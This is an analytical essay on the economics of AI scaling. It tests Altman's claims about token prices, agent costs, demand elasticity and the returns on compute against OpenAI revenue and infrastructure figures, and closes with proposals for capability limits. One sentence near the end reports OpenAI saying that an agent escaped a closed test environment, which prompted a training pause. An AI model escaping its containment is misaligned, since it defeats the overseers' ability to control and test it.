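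Altman described the same change in October 2026, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese version of a podcast interview. He said that a few years earlier it was hard to benefit much from spending more than a dollar on one problem. Then models learned to reason at length, and now a customer can run thousands of teams of agents at once. OpenAI spent about $10 million on its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Altman bet that within a year of the proof OpenAI could repeat it for a hundredth of the cost. If he is right, the cost of that result will have fallen faster than the tenfold a year in his rule, but by then OpenAI may be spending more on a harder problem.

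The effect on customers was already clear by June, when Altman said cost had suddenly become "a huge issue" and the second most common concern he heard from them. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that the heaviest user at OpenAI was using 100 billion tokens a month, a million times the figure of about six years earlier. At Terra's July list prices, that many tokens would cost between $200,000 and $1.2 million. Uber spent its 2026 token budget in four months, according to 许.

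Customers who are charged by the token also bear the risk that an agent wastes tokens or fails. Altman dislikes the practice, and a chapter of the original interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, published by Cheeky Pint (2026), is titled "Token pricing is fake". OpenAI had planned to charge a single price per task for its next generation of models. Huxiu reports that customers objected because they preferred a bill they could check to a price whose basis they could not see. Sixteen months earlier, Altman had written in "The Gentle Singularity" that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was well within grasp, but these customers still wanted to be billed by usage. Some large customers can now choose to pay only when the AI completes its task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

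### Do agents cost more as their tasks get longer?

A rising cost per task is no problem if the length of the tasks agents can complete grows at least as fast. In the December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether it does. If both triple each year, AI stays at the same fraction of a human wage. If costs grow faster, the most capable agents become less competitive with people.

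Ord used a METR chart that plots spending against the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. Dividing spending by task length gives an hourly cost. At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Agents were far more expensive near the limit of the task length they could handle. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour.

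Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He warns that the chart covers few models and that METR only estimated the costs of OpenAI's models, using those of the older o1. The method also tends to overstate costs, because the chart uses the spending limit for each task and agents finish many tasks well below it. The evidence is too weak to establish a trend in hourly costs, but it suggests that buyers need a much larger budget to push an agent to its longest tasks.

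### Does cheaper AI sell enough more?

Altman also claims that "lower prices lead to much more use". 李's *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业* reports that he repeated this at Stanford in 2026, comparing AI to energy, which people use more of when it gets cheaper. The claim is very likely true, but a developer's revenue depends on how much use grows. Revenue is price times use, so after Luna's 80% cut, customers must use five times as many tokens to keep revenue level. Terra's 20% cut requires 1.25 times as many. If all prices fell tenfold a year, use would have to grow tenfold a year to keep revenue level.

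Economists describe how use responds to price with an elasticity, *e*, where use is proportional to price raised to the power −*e*. A price cut raises revenue only if *e* is above one. With an elasticity of 0.8, Luna's cut would raise use 3.6-fold and lower revenue by 28%. With an elasticity of 1.2, it would raise use 6.9-fold and revenue by 38%.

Even strong growth in use may not raise revenue when prices fall. As DNA sequencing became cheaper, customers of Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, sequenced much more. Yet *Sam Altman's Explanation*, by MBI Deep Dives, points out that Illumina's core revenue declined slightly in both 2023 and 2024, because the extra volume did not make up for lower prices.

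OpenAI's usage figures cannot settle the matter for AI. OpenAI reports that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but this may be because they have found new uses or the models have improved. Luna is a better test because its price changed while the model stayed the same. But some of Luna's new use will come from customers who would otherwise have paid for Terra, and OpenAI receives a tenth as much for each token that moves from Terra to Luna.

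## Is added intelligence worth exponentially growing investment?

Altman's first two claims are about the cost of intelligence. The case for paying it depends on his third, that equal steps in intelligence bring super-exponential gains in value. He gives no formula for value, but combining this claim with his first, that intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used, produces a claim that investors could check against their accounts.

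### A formula for value

As before, let *R* be resources and let intelligence be *I* = log₁₀ *R*. If each unit of intelligence multiplies value *V* by a constant factor *g*, then

*V* = *k* × *g*^*I* = *k* × *R*^*a*, with *a* = log₁₀ *g*

where *k* is a constant. Intelligence has dropped out of the right-hand side, so the formula needs no unit of intelligence. The exponent *a* determines how fast value grows with spending.

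| Exponent *a* | Value after 10 times the spending | Value after 100 times the spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 40 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 250 times |

With a fixed *a*, value grows only exponentially with intelligence. For value to grow super-exponentially, *a* must rise as models improve, so one tenfold increase in spending might triple value and a later one might multiply it by 16.

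Spending can pay even when *a* is below one. Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and the first $1 billion creates $100 billion of value. Each further dollar then adds less value than the one before, but still more than a dollar until total spending reaches $2.5 trillion. Better algorithms and new uses increase *k*, which raises that limit. If *a* is above one, each dollar adds more than the last and there is no limit.

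Conversely, investors can still lose money when *a* is above one for society, because they receive only what customers pay. Suppose *a* is 1.2 and spending rises tenfold, but over the same period competition lowers prices, which shifts value to customers and halves the developer's share. Value rises 16-fold, but revenue rises only eightfold, less than spending.

### From $500 billion to $856 billion

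OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, less than three weeks before "Three Observations". Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, describes it as a joint venture in which OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank would together invest up to $500 billion over four years, mainly in American data centres.

That September, "Abundant Intelligence" set a much larger goal of a gigawatt a week. Altman wrote there that 10 gigawatts might let AI find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that without enough compute people would have to choose between them. He gave no cost or date. By November, according to Goldman, OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of capacity, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a gigawatt a week would cost $2.4 trillion a year. OpenAI's revenue was then reportedly about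 $13 billion a year.

These commitments are looser than they sound. Friar (2026) writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that OpenAI prefers renting to owning, negotiates flexible contracts, and commits capital in stages as demand appears.

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. A July presentation for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The July figure may cover a broader category, which could account for part of the 43% increase. The presentation also projected that revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, with a cash shortfall of $278 billion over the five years, down from the $305 billion OpenAI had projected in May. The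 shortfall could shrink while spending rose because partners finance much of the construction.

These sums don't measure working capacity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, but that total covers all the data centres it rents and does not separate out Stargate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

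Much of Stargate is still under construction. Its New Mexico campus was being built in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by late 2028 the campus will have about three times OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025. Thomas (2026) reports in the Cleanview newsletter that construction was also well under way at Stargate Frontier in Texas when the state approved a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant for the site in November.

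### Testing the formula on OpenAI's figures

Friar's January 2026 post contains the best public data for estimating *a*. The table lists her figures for power and annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) alongside Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, which count chips by their speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

| End of year | Power | Computing power, in H100s | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
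|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Electrical power rose 9.5-fold and revenue tenfold, which makes *a* almost exactly one. But newer chips do more calculation per watt, so computing power rose 17-fold, and on that measure *a* is about 0.8.

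Investors care most about dollars. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. If revenue grows from $13 billion to the projected $36 billion, *a* is about 0.9. All three estimates are near one. Super-exponential value requires *a* to rise, and the yearly figures show no clear rise, though a small one could easily be lost in three years of rounded figures.

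It is also unclear whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute. Friar argues that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. But she also describes a cycle in which revenue pays for the next round of compute. If OpenAI bought more compute whenever sales grew, the table would look the same. Any two quantities that triple every year give an *a* of one, even if neither affects the other.

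Brockman's estimate puts *a* slightly below one. According to Goldman, he said that ten times the compute might not bring in ten times the revenue but would come close. This is plausible for a company turning customers away, but compute that serves those customers runs more copies of existing models, while Altman's claim is about the value of smarter models.

Anthropic's growth is better evidence for that claim. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the start of that quarter. That capacity almost certainly did not triple in three months, so Anthropic was earning far more per gigawatt by the end, probably because its models had become more useful for programming and agentic work. Some of this revenue may have come from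 customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI, and that part would be a much smaller gain for society than for Anthropic.

Revenue can also understate social value because it excludes most of the benefit to people who use ChatGPT free and to customers who would have paid more. But it excludes costs to people who live near data centres too. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data-centre construction, and voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure. Two days later, OpenAI repeated a pledge to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need. It also promised to cut their power use when demand is high and to protect other grid users from the cost of cancelled projects. If OpenAI keeps these promises,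 its accounts will reflect more of the social cost, and each gigawatt will be more expensive.

### Revenue and losses in late 2026

OpenAI's third quarter of 2026 appeared to support the value claim. Revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal. The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. These figures imply that costs grew about 24%, half as fast as revenue.

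In dollars, though, costs rose by about $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion, or about 80 cents of extra revenue for each extra dollar of cost. Some of those costs are for research that may earn money later. The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, and including it brings the quarter's loss to $13.5 billion.

Growth then seems to have stopped. The Wall Street Journal reported that annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. OpenAI replied that it is "rapidly growing" and that annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). This does not contradict the report, because the third quarter ended before the two flat months. The Journal's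 sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model only in mid-November, so it cannot explain the lack of growth in October.

Annualised revenue is an uncertain measure. In *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) explains that OpenAI combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products. In October it gave a figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier. Two months is also too short to establish a trend. If OpenAI has 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, $50 billion would be $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt, at or somewhat below the ratio in Friar's figures.

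### Is a longer task worth proportionally more?

Another way to estimate *a* is to price the work that agents do. If a human professional earns a constant hourly wage, a two-hour task is worth twice as much as a one-hour task. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the best models could complete tasks about seven times as long when given 20 times as many tokens. At a constant wage, that makes *a* about 0.65, so spending ten times as much on inference would multiply value by only 4.5.

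Assuming a constant wage is probably too pessimistic. A person who hands an agent a two-day project has less to plan and check than one who hands over sixteen separate one-hour tasks. Senior staff, who can be trusted with long projects, also earn more per hour than juniors. But in this example, value keeps pace with token use only if doubling the length of a task makes it almost three times as valuable. This may be true of some projects, but it is a lot to assume for all of them.

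Value can also jump when a model becomes good enough to do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A client has little use for an agent that fails 39 projects in 40 but may well pay for one that succeeds on two in five, so value could easily grow faster than spending between those levels. The index cannot show that this will continue, because the success rate can rise only another 2.4-fold before reaching 100%.

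OpenAI's $10 million Navier–Stokes proof is a more extreme case. In 2025 Brockman had asked people to imagine an entire Stargate data centre thinking about one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, the next year. Altman put the company's total spending on mathematics in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Huxiu. Weaker models could not have produced the proof at any realistic price, so a modest gain in intelligence made a historic result possible.

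This fits the idea of super-exponential value, but its dollar value is hard to estimate. The prize for solving a Millennium Problem is $1 million, a tenth of the cost of the compute. The proof may be worth far more to science, but OpenAI will receive very little of its value as income.

### Todd's evidence and Luria's doubts

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd finds signs that AI progress may be starting to accelerate, but thinks it is too early to tell. One sign is revenue, which he considers the hardest benchmark to game because customers have to pay. The combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

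Todd acknowledges that the growth rate rose partly because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so this shift would have pushed combined growth towards tenfold even if neither company had sped up. Todd adds that Anthropic, having caught up with OpenAI, may now slow to the pace of the whole field.

Todd's evidence on compute prices is more persuasive. The price of renting an H100 had been falling about 30% a year, but then it rose 30% in four months, to around $2 an hour. He estimates that one H100 can run about ten GPT-5-level AI workers, so each costs about 20 cents an hour, compared with roughly $50 for an American office worker. If AI workers became true substitutes for office workers, buyers could bid compute prices much higher.

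If *a* is below one and *k* is fixed, each extra chip should be worth less as the world installs more. The world's stock of AI computing power was tripling every year, so a rising rental price for chips suggests that either *a* is above one or *k* is growing quickly. Either would favour more investment. But prices would also rise if there were a temporary shortage, or if buyers were spending investors' money rather than their own earnings.

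Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, argues that deals in which AI companies and their suppliers invest in one another can artificially prop up valuations. Goldman gives the example of Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI for cash, takes shares in the company, and has reportedly discussed guaranteeing its loans. If Nvidia's money helps OpenAI buy Nvidia's chips, those sales are weak evidence that anyone outside these deals values what OpenAI builds with them. Luria warned of "some deflating activity" if investors decide that the companies have become too entangled.

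Luria's argument is a strong reason not to treat investment or share prices as proof of value, but it is weaker against revenue from outside customers. At OpenAI, that revenue had almost quadrupled by late 2026, from the $13 billion a year reported when he gave his warning. But it still covers only about half of OpenAI's costs, so the company depends on the investors whose confidence Luria doubts.

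### How long investment can keep growing

Even if the returns are good, the money may run short. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the rest of the industry because they started with a small share of the world's AI compute, probably 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which the two companies start with a combined share of 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world total each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centres.

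Worldwide investment in AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American economic output. Once the leading developers have used up their room to expand, quadrupling their compute every year would require worldwide spending to more than double annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of America's present output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A super-exponential rise in value could produce that growth, but it would have to affect the economy within a few years.

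### A reason to stop

In November 2026, Altman gave a different reason why scaling might have to pause. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for industry-wide limits on AI development. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman formally proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Like Pachocki, they favoured perplexity as the measure.

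The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The improvement in safety methods would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

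That describes the text fairly accurately. But OpenAI also says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If so, OpenAI has already put safety ahead of scaling once without a shared rule.

The proposal still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and it would limit capability rather than spending. A developer that reached a limit could keep investing in safety research, cheaper inference or more copies of its existing models. While the limit held, that investment would have to pay for itself through wider use of existing intelligence. Altman's third claim in "Three Observations" is about the super-exponential value of making models smarter, so it gives no reason to expect super-exponential returns from wider use.
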